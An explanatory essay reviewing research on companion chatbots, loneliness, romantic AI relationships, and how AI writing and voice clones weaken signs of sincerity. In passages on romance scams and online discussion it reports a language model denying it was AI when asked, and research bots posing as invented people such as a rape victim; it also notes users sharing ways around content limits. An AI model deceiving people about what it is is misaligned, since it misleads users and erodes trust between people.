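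People were already talking to each other less before ChatGPT existed. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl analysed audio recordings of more than 2,000 people and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. Chatbots can't have caused that decline, but they may be prolonging it or making up for some of the lost conversation.

Chatbots can also lead to more contact between people. In another experiment from Dunn's laboratory, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, seemingly because they had worked out how to begin.

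A direct test would recruit people who already spend hours with a companion chatbot, ask a random half to cut down for several months, and track how much both halves see other people. Contact should rise in the half that cut down if chatbots displace people, and stay the same if heavy users simply have nobody to see.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring feelings over different time frames. De Freitas's team asked how people felt around the time of a chat, while Li's team asked about loneliness in general after two weeks. Li's students also felt better after talking to Sam. People can also feel cared for by a chatbot without being less lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer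 the bond, the more care and belonging people felt with the AI, but the groups differed little in how lonely they were.

The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot did well compared with no activity, but no better than a journal or a word game. It did as well as a human stranger after one conversation, but worse after two weeks. One conversation with a stranger is mostly pleasant small talk, which a chatbot can match. By the tenth day, the stranger knows about your exam and may want to get lunch.

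The surveys' results look worse than the experiments' largely because people in surveys choose how much they use a chatbot. Random assignment gives a chatbot to cheerful people with busy social lives as well as to the recently divorced, but the second kind of person is more common on an app such as Replika. This may not explain the whole difference, mainly because Folk and Dunn's study found a small harmful effect after accounting for earlier loneliness. Their study also lasted about five times as long as the four trials combined, and a slow effect might need that long to appear.

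### Teenagers

The trials and year-long studies described here cover adults and university students. The evidence on younger people comes mostly from single surveys, which can mislead even when the differences they find are large. In the Common Sense Media survey, for example, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely, compared with 33% of those who used it rarely or never.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of children are lonely and that AI has no effect on their loneliness. If 28% of the lonely children and 16% of the others use it daily, then every 1,000 children include 112 daily users who are lonely and 96 who aren't, so 54% of daily users are lonely. If 22% of the lonely children and 30% of the others use it rarely or never, then 33% of the children in that group are lonely. So a moderate tendency for lonely children to seek out AI would reproduce the whole gap.

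Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt studied whether lonely Danish high-school students were turning to chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues count the study among research linking companion chatbots to loneliness or less social contact. Like the American survey, it fits the first half of Folk and Dunn's loop, in which loneliness comes before chatbot use.

Li's study of first-year students is the closest thing to experimental evidence on teenagers. Two weeks with a supportive chatbot did the students no measurable harm, but contact with a classmate did them more good. These results may not hold for a 13-year-old, because first-year students have had years of practice at making friends, while a younger teenager may be using a chatbot during the years when that practice happens. A chatbot that never takes offence could help a shy child practise social skills, or could let the child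 avoid learning them. No trial has followed children for long enough to show which is more common.

### People with few alternatives

A texting partner is a good remedy for a student surrounded by other students, but suggesting one is less useful to an 85-year-old who can't leave the house. Dunn says chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as some of the elderly, and compares them to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor replacement for dinner.

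*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that, among older people surveyed in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, and that the difference was larger for those with fewer human ties. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which using AI companions was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the very lonely.

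In the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, by contrast, people with small social networks who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower wellbeing, Stanford HAI reports. Everyone surveyed already used Character.AI, so the survey compares people who rely on a chatbot for support with people who use one for fun. Those who rely on it probably have more to cope with, which could explain their lower wellbeing. In Guangzhou the bias could favour chatbots, because an old person who has learned to chat with an AI may be healthier and better educated than one who hasn't.

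The Guangzhou survey also found that, among people who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even after allowing for how often they used it and how many people they had around them. A chatbot might therefore help an isolated person when it is one of several comforts but harm them when it is the only one. Alternatively, loneliness may cause the dependence. Dunn calls the effect on severely lonely people an urgent and open question. A trial could answer it without withholding a service from anyone, by giving a chatbot to half the people on a waiting list for a befriending service while they wait.

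## Romantic and sexual relationships with chatbots

Some users come to see their companion chatbot as a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse. They may exchange endearments with it, act out sex in text or hold a wedding. Critics worry that these relationships make people worse at living with each other, while some users call theirs the best they have had. Almost all the evidence comes from one-off surveys or from people who chose to post about their AI partners, so it rarely shows cause and effect.

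### How many people have an AI partner

Estimates of romantic relationships with chatbots in American surveys range from 1% to 28%. The highest figure comes from Vantage Point, a counselling practice, and was reported in The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a 'romantic relationship'*. The lowest, from Family Studies and YouGov, appears in a comparison by Gizmodo. The surveys covered different groups. The dating company Match asked single people, and Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?* gives the wording of the question. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* and Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* both report surveys of adults in general. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who had a human partner, and also cites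 a Gallup figure for young adults.

| Source | Americans surveyed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family Studies and YouGov, via Gizmodo | Adults under 40 | Already having an AI companion | 1% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Adults online | Romantic chat in the past six months | About 2% |
| Verasight | Adults | Ever feeling an emotional or romantic connection | 6% |
| Gallup, via Willoughby and colleagues | Aged 18 to 28 | An AI girlfriend or boyfriend, at least monthly | 10% |
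| Willoughby and colleagues | Aged 18 to 30, with a human partner | "Often" chatting with a romantic AI | 15% |
| Match, via Alice 96.5 | Singles | Ever using AI as a "romantic companion" | 16% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Adults | Ever chatting with an AI meant to simulate a partner | 19% |
| Vantage Point, via The Independent | Adults | Ever having an "intimate or romantic" relationship | 28% |

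Match gave the example of a romantic companion as an AI that provides the companionship or emotional support people usually get from a partner. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for comfort after a bad day could therefore have answered yes. The 19% includes anyone who tried a romantic chatbot once out of curiosity. The 2% is the most concrete figure because it refers to one activity in a fixed period. It comes from the 9% of companion users in the Elon survey who had used AI for romantic chat.

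Careless answers also inflate estimates of rare behaviour. If 2% of people have an AI partner and 5% of the rest tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke, a survey will report about 7%. The most reliable figures suggest that a few per cent of American adults use chatbots romantically, and perhaps one in ten of those in their twenties. Even on Character.AI, a companion platform, only 11.8% of users in the Stanford survey described their chatbot in romantic terms.

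### What users describe

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. Some members wear wedding rings or use an image generator to make pictures of themselves with their AI partners. When one member told their two children about an AI boyfriend based on the rapper Drake, the elder stared as if their parent had "married Siri".

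In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship began by accident, mostly during practical tasks, while in 6.5% the user had sought it out. Posts mentioned ChatGPT far more often (36.7%) than Replika (1.6%), although Replika users have their own forum.

About a quarter of the posts (25.4%) described a clear overall benefit, and 3.0% described a clear overall harm. The most common benefit was less loneliness (12.2%), and one member said a companion had helped them cut down on alcohol. Emotional dependence appeared in 9.5% of posts, confusion about reality in 4.6% and avoidance of human relationships in 4.3%. Some users had grown bored, including one who could predict what the companion would say next and found that its sweet words now sounded hollow.

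These are shares of posts, not of users. A language model classified the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Happy stories are also welcome on the forum, and people who give up on their AI partners have little reason to stay. The paper describes 72.1% of users as single, but this figure includes posts that never mention a human partner. Another analysis of Reddit posts, *Technically Love* (2026), found more mixed feelings. Only 6% of its posts were grouped under happy, intimate relationships with an AI, and many others described satisfaction declining over time.

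### What companies allow

Romantic companionship was the main need in 23.3% of the forum's posts, and sexual or intimate connection in only 3.2%. Among the young adults Willoughby and colleagues surveyed, 13% often roleplayed romantically or sexually with an AI, and 11% often used one to generate explicit content.

Limits on romantic and sexual content depend on the product. Some specialist programs are made to produce this material for adults, and people in that survey used them as well as general assistants, most often ChatGPT. Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in 2023, then restored it for existing users. In 2025 a ChatGPT user complained on the forum that, since GPT-4o's return, it "pretty much won't go any further than a kiss".

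Members shared instructions for getting around such limits, so a company's policy doesn't fully determine what its users get. A change in the limits can also feel like rejection. One user, "happily married" to an AI for ten months, couldn't stop crying after it turned down their affection for the first time.

### Romance and signs of addiction

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether signs of addiction vary with the role a companion chatbot plays. They used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between a person and a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities, and to assign each companion one of ten roles. Friends made up 36% of the interactions, romantic partners 31% and soulmates under 2%. They then used the model to look for six signs from the psychologist Mark Griffiths's account of behavioural addiction, including preoccupation,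 using the chatbot to change one's mood, and disruption of the rest of life.

Interactions with chatbots acting as romantic partners often showed mood change (38%), preoccupation (29%) and strong attachment (15%). But disruption of daily life was most closely linked to chatbots in the less intimate roles of coach (25%), guardian (19%) and friend (17%). Romantic chatbots may therefore preoccupy people without doing the most damage to their work and relationships. Or people may look for a coach when their lives are already going badly, and the software may have wrongly classified their existing problems as effects of the chatbot.

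The signs of addiction are also far from a diagnosis. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left "blushing and squirming" and distracted at work, which counted as two signs. Human raters checked a sample of 40 interactions and found that the model was 80% accurate on these signs.

### A partner who never objects

"When you're talking to AI, you are always right. You're always interesting," 18-year-old Ganesh Nair told Fortune (2025). A human partner can get bored by your story, want to spend Christmas with their own parents and remember what you said in the last argument. Coping with this takes patience and compromise, which people learn largely through practice. Critics make three claims about people with chatbot partners, each of which could be true without the others: they lose this practice, they come to expect too much of humans, and they neglect or hurt the partners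 they already have.

Companions generally offer users no resistance, but there are exceptions. One forum member proposed on one knee, and the companion refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The member kept courting "her" until "she relented". Another planned to randomize a companion's mood, health, sleep and hunger so that it would not always be the same. But users can remove this resistance. A refusal that always gives way to persistence may be worse preparation for a human relationship than no refusal at all.

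The concern that users lose practice at relationships has the least evidence, because none of these studies measured whether they became worse at arguing, apologising or compromising. Willoughby and colleagues found that 54% of people who used AI companions while in a relationship did so to replace specific human relationships. On Reddit, one user compared choosing an AI over men to choosing filet mignon over a gas station hot dog. But people can start avoiding relationships before they turn to a chatbot. Another user had already lost interest in dating because it wasn't worth the risk of being hurt. Nair gives an example closer to what critics fear. A friend relied on an AI companion for heart-to-heart conversations with his girlfriend, then had a chatbot write the text that ended their two-year relationship.

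There is more evidence on what people expect of their partners, but it is hard to interpret. Among frequent users of romantic AI in the *Secret Soulmates* survey, 60% wished their partner behaved more like the chatbot, and 68% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the chatbot. The chatbot may have raised their standards, or people with inattentive partners may have sought out a chatbot. The best causal evidence comes from the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, in which social satisfaction fell slightly, but participants discussed personal problems with the chatbot rather than having a romance with it.

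Willoughby and colleagues looked for harm to existing relationships among the 9% of their sample who often both chatted and roleplayed with a romantic AI. They compared this group with everyone else in the sample, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Predicted chance of reporting | Everyone else | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| A highly satisfying relationship | 49% | 57% |
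| A highly stable relationship | 42% | 28% |
| High-quality communication | 82% | 74% |

The report's claim that frequent use lowers the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46% refers to the odds, which fall from 0.74 to 0.39. The probability falls by a third. The reported 40% decrease for communication also refers to the odds, and corresponds to a fall in probability of about a tenth. The higher satisfaction came only from physical intimacy, and frequent users also reported slightly more sex with their human partners.

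These differences are large enough to take seriously, but the survey can't establish the claim, made in a summary heading, that AI partners "decrease the stability" of relationships. The researchers acknowledge that people may turn to a chatbot because their relationship is failing. The sample also missed some of its quotas, with 11% Hispanic participants instead of 18%. Both institutes behind the report exist partly to promote marriage and family life, which is a reason to check their interpretation but not to dismiss their data.

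### How human partners see it

Researchers have mostly asked users what their partners think, not the partners themselves. In the same survey, 30% of regular users said their partner knew nothing about the chatbot, and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware. Posts on the Reddit forum described use with a partner's knowledge more often (4.1%) than secret use (0.7%), but people willing to post about an AI lover probably have less to hide.

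Partners who do know react in different ways. One member's boyfriend said he was no longer comfortable with her AI companion, Cipher, and she was torn between them. Another's husband welcomed the AI relationship because he saw it changing his wife for the better. Denise Marigold, who studies relationships, chatted with a Replika boyfriend for a few weeks, with the approval of her husband of 20 years, for *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026).

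Polls suggest that many people would object to a partner's romance with a chatbot, though fewer than would object to a human rival. In a Kinsey Institute survey of singles, reported by Vice, 29% said a romantic bond with an AI was infidelity. Nearly a third said the same of sexting with an AI, compared with 72% for sexting with a person. In a poll by Talker Research, 24% of Americans thought flirting with AI was cheating. Two in five singles aged 18 to 39 would refuse to date someone who uses an AI companion app, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026).

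People can object to a partner's relationship with a chatbot without believing that the chatbot is a person. Some online commenters quoted in *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) called dating an AI "emotional infidelity" because users invest more feeling in it than in a game. Secrecy can also hurt on its own. A woman may not care that her husband flirts with software, but still mind that he has spent a year telling it things he wouldn't tell her.

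### Rehearsal, comfort and knowing what it is

Defenders reply that a patient partner can be good practice for someone shy or badly hurt. A forum member with borderline personality disorder wrote that constantly looking for signs of rejection made talking to people exhausting, and that conversations with an AI companion gave them energy to "invest into talking more to my human friends". But only 0.1% of posts described using an AI as practice for human relationships. More posts described human relationships improving (3.1%) than suffering (2.0%), though the forum's bias towards happy stories could easily account for that difference.

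For people without a partner, a chatbot may not be replacing a human relationship. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) summarises earlier research that found dissatisfaction with human relationships to be one of the main reasons people turn to AI companions. Someone who has given up on dating after an abusive marriage may reasonably prefer affection from a chatbot to none. How much they lose depends on whether they would otherwise have tried dating again, which a survey of current users can't show.

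Users also object that critics treat them as deluded. One user regularly asked an AI partner, Wren, about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and found that this made the feelings stronger. Other users are less clear about what they are talking to. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing. Only 1.9% of the Reddit posts clearly distinguished the AI from a person, but the forum bans debate about AI consciousness, so members may have more doubts than they post.

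### Does intimacy require someone who can care back?

Willoughby and colleagues call these exchanges "counterfeit" and argue that they can't be relationships because they lack give and take. A respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center similarly argued that the AI doesn't gain self-worth from how its user feels about it, and said, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

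The disagreement is partly about what "reciprocal" means. De Freitas counts AI companions as reciprocal because they can respond to what a particular user does. Critics use the word to mean that each partner cares about the other and can make the other's life better or worse. If a chatbot has no experiences, as most people assume, its relationship with a user isn't reciprocal in the critics' sense, no matter how warmly it replies.

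A defender can accept this but deny that love has to be returned. Parents love newborns who can't yet love them, and people go on loving a spouse who can no longer recognise anyone because of dementia. The critic can answer that the baby and the spouse still benefit from that love, whereas with a chatbot there may be nobody to benefit. Forum members often avoid comparing AI companions with people, and describe them as "something else" that matters in its own right.

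Happiness alone doesn't show whether a romantic relationship with a chatbot is good for the user. A man whose wife only pretends to love him may be happy too, and most people would think his marriage lacked something important. Unlike him, a user who understands that nobody loves them back is not deceived, so a critic who calls that user worse off has to identify something they have given up. That is easy if the user ignores a willing spouse, but much harder if they have no prospect of a human partner.

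## How machine writing weakens signs of sincerity and identity

A friend of Ganesh Nair broke up with his girlfriend using a text that a chatbot wrote, and she presumably thought the words were his own. Readers judge whether a message is authentic partly by the effort that seems to have gone into it, and chatbots make that effort easy to fake.

### Why effort is evidence

Economists use "signal" for an action that requires money or effort and reveals something hidden about the person who takes it. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973 with education as his example. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find degrees easier to earn.

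An apology can work the same way. Someone who is sorry to have missed a friend's wedding has already thought about how the friend must have felt, so they can write a specific, thoughtful apology fairly easily. Someone who doesn't care has to work out what to regret, and may find it tedious or humiliating to write.

Suppose being forgiven is worth 10 units of effort to both a sincere person and an insincere one, and a good apology takes the sincere person 4 units and the insincere person 12. If AI writes the apology, it takes each of them 1 unit.

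| | Sincere person | Insincere person |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from writing a good apology | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Net gain from sending one that AI wrote | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Without AI, only sincere people write good apologies, so a friend who receives one can be certain that the sender means it. With AI, everyone sends one. If 70% of people who owe an apology are sincere, Bayes' rule gives

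P(sincere, given a good apology) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 70%

This is what the friend believed before opening the message, so the apology no longer provides any information about the sender, though it may be as moving as ever. If the friend forgives only when at least 80% sure that the sender is sincere, sincere people are no longer forgiven. Writing the apology themselves doesn't help, because the friend can't tell who wrote it.

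The loss depends on how many people use AI. If only half of the insincere people did, the friend could still be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%, sure that the apology was sincere. The loss also depends on how much effort a good apology takes, since the signal works only if the reward is worth the effort for a sincere person but not for an insincere one. If AI cut the effort to 1 for the sincere person and 3 for the insincere person, a good apology would still be three times as hard for the insincere person, but both would send one to gain 10.

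Even before AI, whether someone wrote an apology was an imperfect sign of sincerity. A sincere person with dyslexia, or one writing in a second language, might have found the apology too hard to write, and the friend would have taken their silence for indifference. AI makes the apology easy enough for that person to write.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Job applications are easier to study in bulk than apologies because they leave records. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They used a language model to score a large share of the cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each was tailored to the job, and used click records to estimate how long applicants had spent on them.

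Before ChatGPT, applicants who took longer sent more tailored letters, and the same person's letters were also more tailored when they took longer. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half, so even a small effort can be an informative signal. A letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the chance of being hired as much as asking for about $26 less. By 2024 this had fallen to about $15. Because the scores also varied more by then, the published estimates imply a proportionally larger fall per point on the scale, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

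Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used more than five million job applications to study the introduction of that tool in April 2023. Afterwards, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The link with replies weakened by 70% for letters written with it, but also by 36% for letters written without it. The 36% drop is the loss to honest writers we would expect from the apology example, although some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead.

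It is less clear whether employers ended up hiring worse people. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information, and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes, and real letters kept some of their value. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled, but employers could have filled the same number of jobs with less able workers. Employers also began to rely more on past work and reviews when choosing whom to contact, which helps established workers and hurts newcomers.

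In personal life, people rely on their memory of how someone has behaved, much as buyers rely on reviews. Someone who receives a suspiciously polished condolence letter from a friend of twenty years can still judge the friend's sincerity by those years. On a dating app, people have only a stranger's messages to judge by, so writing that takes little effort to produce probably does more damage to trust between people who barely know each other.

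### Can readers tell?

Writing could still signal sincerity and identity if readers recognised machine writing and ignored it, but early evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether dating, job and home-rental profiles were written by a person or by a language model from before ChatGPT. In the main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much.

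People's guesses followed shared ideas, some of which were wrong. They thought mentions of family and the word "I" pointed to a human author, though neither did. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, but mistakes were more common in human profiles. The researchers then selected AI profiles that fitted these ideas of human writing. People thought humans had written these profiles 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles that humans had written.

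Even in conversation, which gives people more chances to catch a machine, participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) often mistook one for a person. They chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, they chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They also chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so some of the errors reflect participants' poor judgment more than the machines' skill at imitating people.

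*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish version in which the researchers expected the language and culture to reveal the model. Judges identified it correctly in 17 of 36 games, were wrong in 16 and couldn't decide in three.

Passing for a particular person should be harder than passing for human. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), an AI system imitated one of the researchers, drawing on ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with both the AI and the researcher, and 13 correctly picked the researcher. Guessing could easily produce that score, but with so few rounds the true rate of correct picks could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also favoured the AI. Players had to discuss set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and couldn't ask what they had given each other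 for a birthday, as a suspicious friend could outside the study.

Some readers are much better at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often wrote with language models read 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. However, an article contains far more clues than a four-line message of sympathy, and the models tested are now almost two years old. Most people lack these readers' skill, and it is hard to teach quickly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Professional experience with texts isn't enough either. In one experiment reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages.

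### Voices

Someone who doubts a message can ask for a phone call, but AI can imitate voices too. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each. In one experiment, listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time. In another, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners judged AI voices that didn't copy a particular person to be human much less often, about 40% of the time.

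A clone also has to sound like the right person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a clone and its source were the same person about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger test with 1,290 listeners, the figure was only 59%, but listeners matched two real recordings of one person not much more often, at 69%. In most trials, the listener couldn't name the speaker. People match familiar voices more accurately, so a mother might do better with her son's voice, unless the caller has frightened her.

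Machines still had difficulty with live conversation in 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played people short recorded dialogues with nine voice systems, and listeners took the systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time. Listeners could tell the systems were machines by their stiff rhythm and weak emotional expression, although the systems' understanding of the conversation was close to human. The tests ended in September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

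Good voice clones also make people doubt real voices, so a son who really is in trouble may have a harder time convincing his mother. Lavan and colleagues played the same human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners. The group that heard them mixed with the less convincing AI voices judged 81% of them to be human, while the group that heard them mixed with clones judged only 62% to be. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found something similar with clips of scam calls, where most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. That experiment had only 22 listeners, too few to give a reliable error rate.

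### Romance scams

In a romance scam, a criminal courts someone by text for weeks and then persuades them to hand over money, often for a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of human trafficking. From late 2024 the team also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Nobody described a fully automated scam, partly because forced labour was still cheaper.

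To test whether AI could do the courting, the researchers asked 22 volunteers to text two new acquaintances for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more. On the last day, each acquaintance asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

Those percentages amount to about ten people and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, so the apps themselves may explain part of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a practised swindler might have done better. There is firmer evidence that a week of daily texting didn't expose the machine. One volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the denial. After learning the truth, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

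Weeks of attentive messages used to be fairly good evidence of interest, because they took hours of someone's time. Scammers have to spend that time too, which is why they drop people who have little money or seldom reply. If writing such messages comes to take almost no effort, scammers will have less reason to be selective, and people with modest savings will become worth deceiving.

### Hidden bots in online discussion

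People can also use chatbots to fake personal experience. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. The forum banned undisclosed use of AI. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

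Readers give weight to survivors' testimony because they assume that few people would lie about it. Members who answered with their own experiences were confiding in someone who didn't exist, and they now have a reason to doubt the next real survivor who posts. Bots can also make a view seem widely shared, because ten accounts that agree look like ten people even if one person runs them all.

### Counterfeit people and greeting cards

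The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass as human to forged money in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, and enough forgeries make people wary of real notes too. Dennett argued that these systems would damage the trust on which society and democracy depend. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, which is much stricter than the disclosure rules some lawmakers have since adopted.

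One reply is that people have always borrowed words. Presidents have speechwriters, etiquette books contain model letters of condolence, and people send birthday cards with verses written by strangers without being thought dishonest. This is a good defence of someone who is truly sorry and asks a chatbot for help wording an apology. They are a real person who means the apology, so they aren't counterfeit in Dennett's sense.

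But older writing aids were easier to recognise or harder to get. People know that the card company wrote the verse in a greeting card, so they look at the handwritten line underneath, or are glad that the sender remembered the date. Model letters tend to sound generic. A ghostwriter could produce something personal and convincing, but few people would hire one to write an apology to their sister. A chatbot can write an apology that suits the quarrel, in seconds and for almost nothing, and the sister may have no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

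The sister is deceived only if she assumes that the apology was written without AI's help. If everyone came to expect such help, an apology would be like a birthday card, which shows that the sender thought of you but not how much. Nobody would be misled, but sincere people would still have lost a way to prove that they mean it. They would need to do something that AI hasn't made easy, such as taking a two-hour train to apologise in person, which is harder when the other person lives abroad.

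## How people judge messages written with AI

Most readers can't reliably recognise AI writing, but when the sender admits that AI wrote a message or an app labels it, they usually think less of the sender. Researchers measure this disclosure penalty by showing people the same message with different accounts of who wrote it.

### One email, four accounts of its author

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. In the table, zero is the average rating across all groups.

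| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex sent a chatbot's text unchanged | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing about who wrote it | 0.43 |

The disclosure penalty, which is the gap between the first two rows, is very large (*d* = 1.69). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 95% of people who thought Alex wrote the email rated Alex higher than the average person who thought a chatbot did. But this compares two extremes, and many people use AI just to fix a few sentences. Participants may also be harsher on an imaginary Alex than on a real friend.

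People who didn't know who wrote the email rated Alex as highly as those who knew Alex had written it. The first group seem not to have considered AI, although 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new people and different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner, and got the same result (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*).

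Using AI didn't make people more suspicious of others. Molnar writes in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* (The Conversation) that people who used AI at least every other day were slightly more forgiving when they knew AI had written a message. When they knew nothing about the author, they were as likely as everyone else to assume a person had written it.

Zhu and Molnar suggest several reasons for this trust. People may not think of AI unless something brings it to mind. They may also feel that wrongly accusing a friend is worse than being fooled, or prefer to think well of their friends. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but that only 34% of the people close to them had.

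The "could be either" group allows a rough estimate of how suspicious people are after a reminder. If their impression is an average of the two certain cases, weighted by the probability *p* that AI wrote the email, then

0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

which makes *p* about 19%. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, given how many people use AI for messages. But the 46% is a share of people, not of messages. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, and that includes light editing. A one-in-five guess that AI wrote an entire email may therefore be about right, or even too suspicious. The stronger evidence of naivety is that people showed no suspicion at all without a reminder. The first experiment took place in late 2024, however, and readers may have become warier since.

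### Why readers mark the sender down

People may penalize the sender for making less effort, or because the words may not express what the sender feels. In the second experiment, participants rated the sender's mental effort and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Dolan reports that both ratings were lower when participants knew AI had written the message, and that together they statistically accounted for the whole penalty. This fits both explanations, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant who is annoyed with the sender may give low marks on every question, whatever caused the annoyance.

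*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested a third explanation, that a message written with AI reveals less about the sender's character. If so, labelling a message as written with AI should hurt the reputation of someone who apologises but protect that of someone who writes something unpleasant. If people just disliked AI users, the label would hurt the sender's reputation whatever the message said.

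Their 399 participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. For half of them, a note said that AI had helped with parts of it. In the first of two studies, participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the answers into a score:

score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

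A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't indicate whether John is warm or cold. Without the label, his apology scored 0.75 and a message blaming the participant scored 0.39, but both scored 0.50 with it. The signalling model predicts this result for an apology that AI has made equally easy for everyone.

In the second study, participants rated John's warmth directly on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his rating from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he said thank you. With the label, his rating rose from 4.08 to 4.22 when he blamed the participant and from 4.08 to 4.31 when he bragged.

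Those two increases were small enough to be due to chance, as was the change in blame in the first study. The results therefore show that a label hurts senders of kind messages more than senders of unkind ones, but they don't show that it makes an unkind sender seem nicer. Assertiveness also lowered John's warmth score, so he could have gained points by seeming too timid to write his own complaint.

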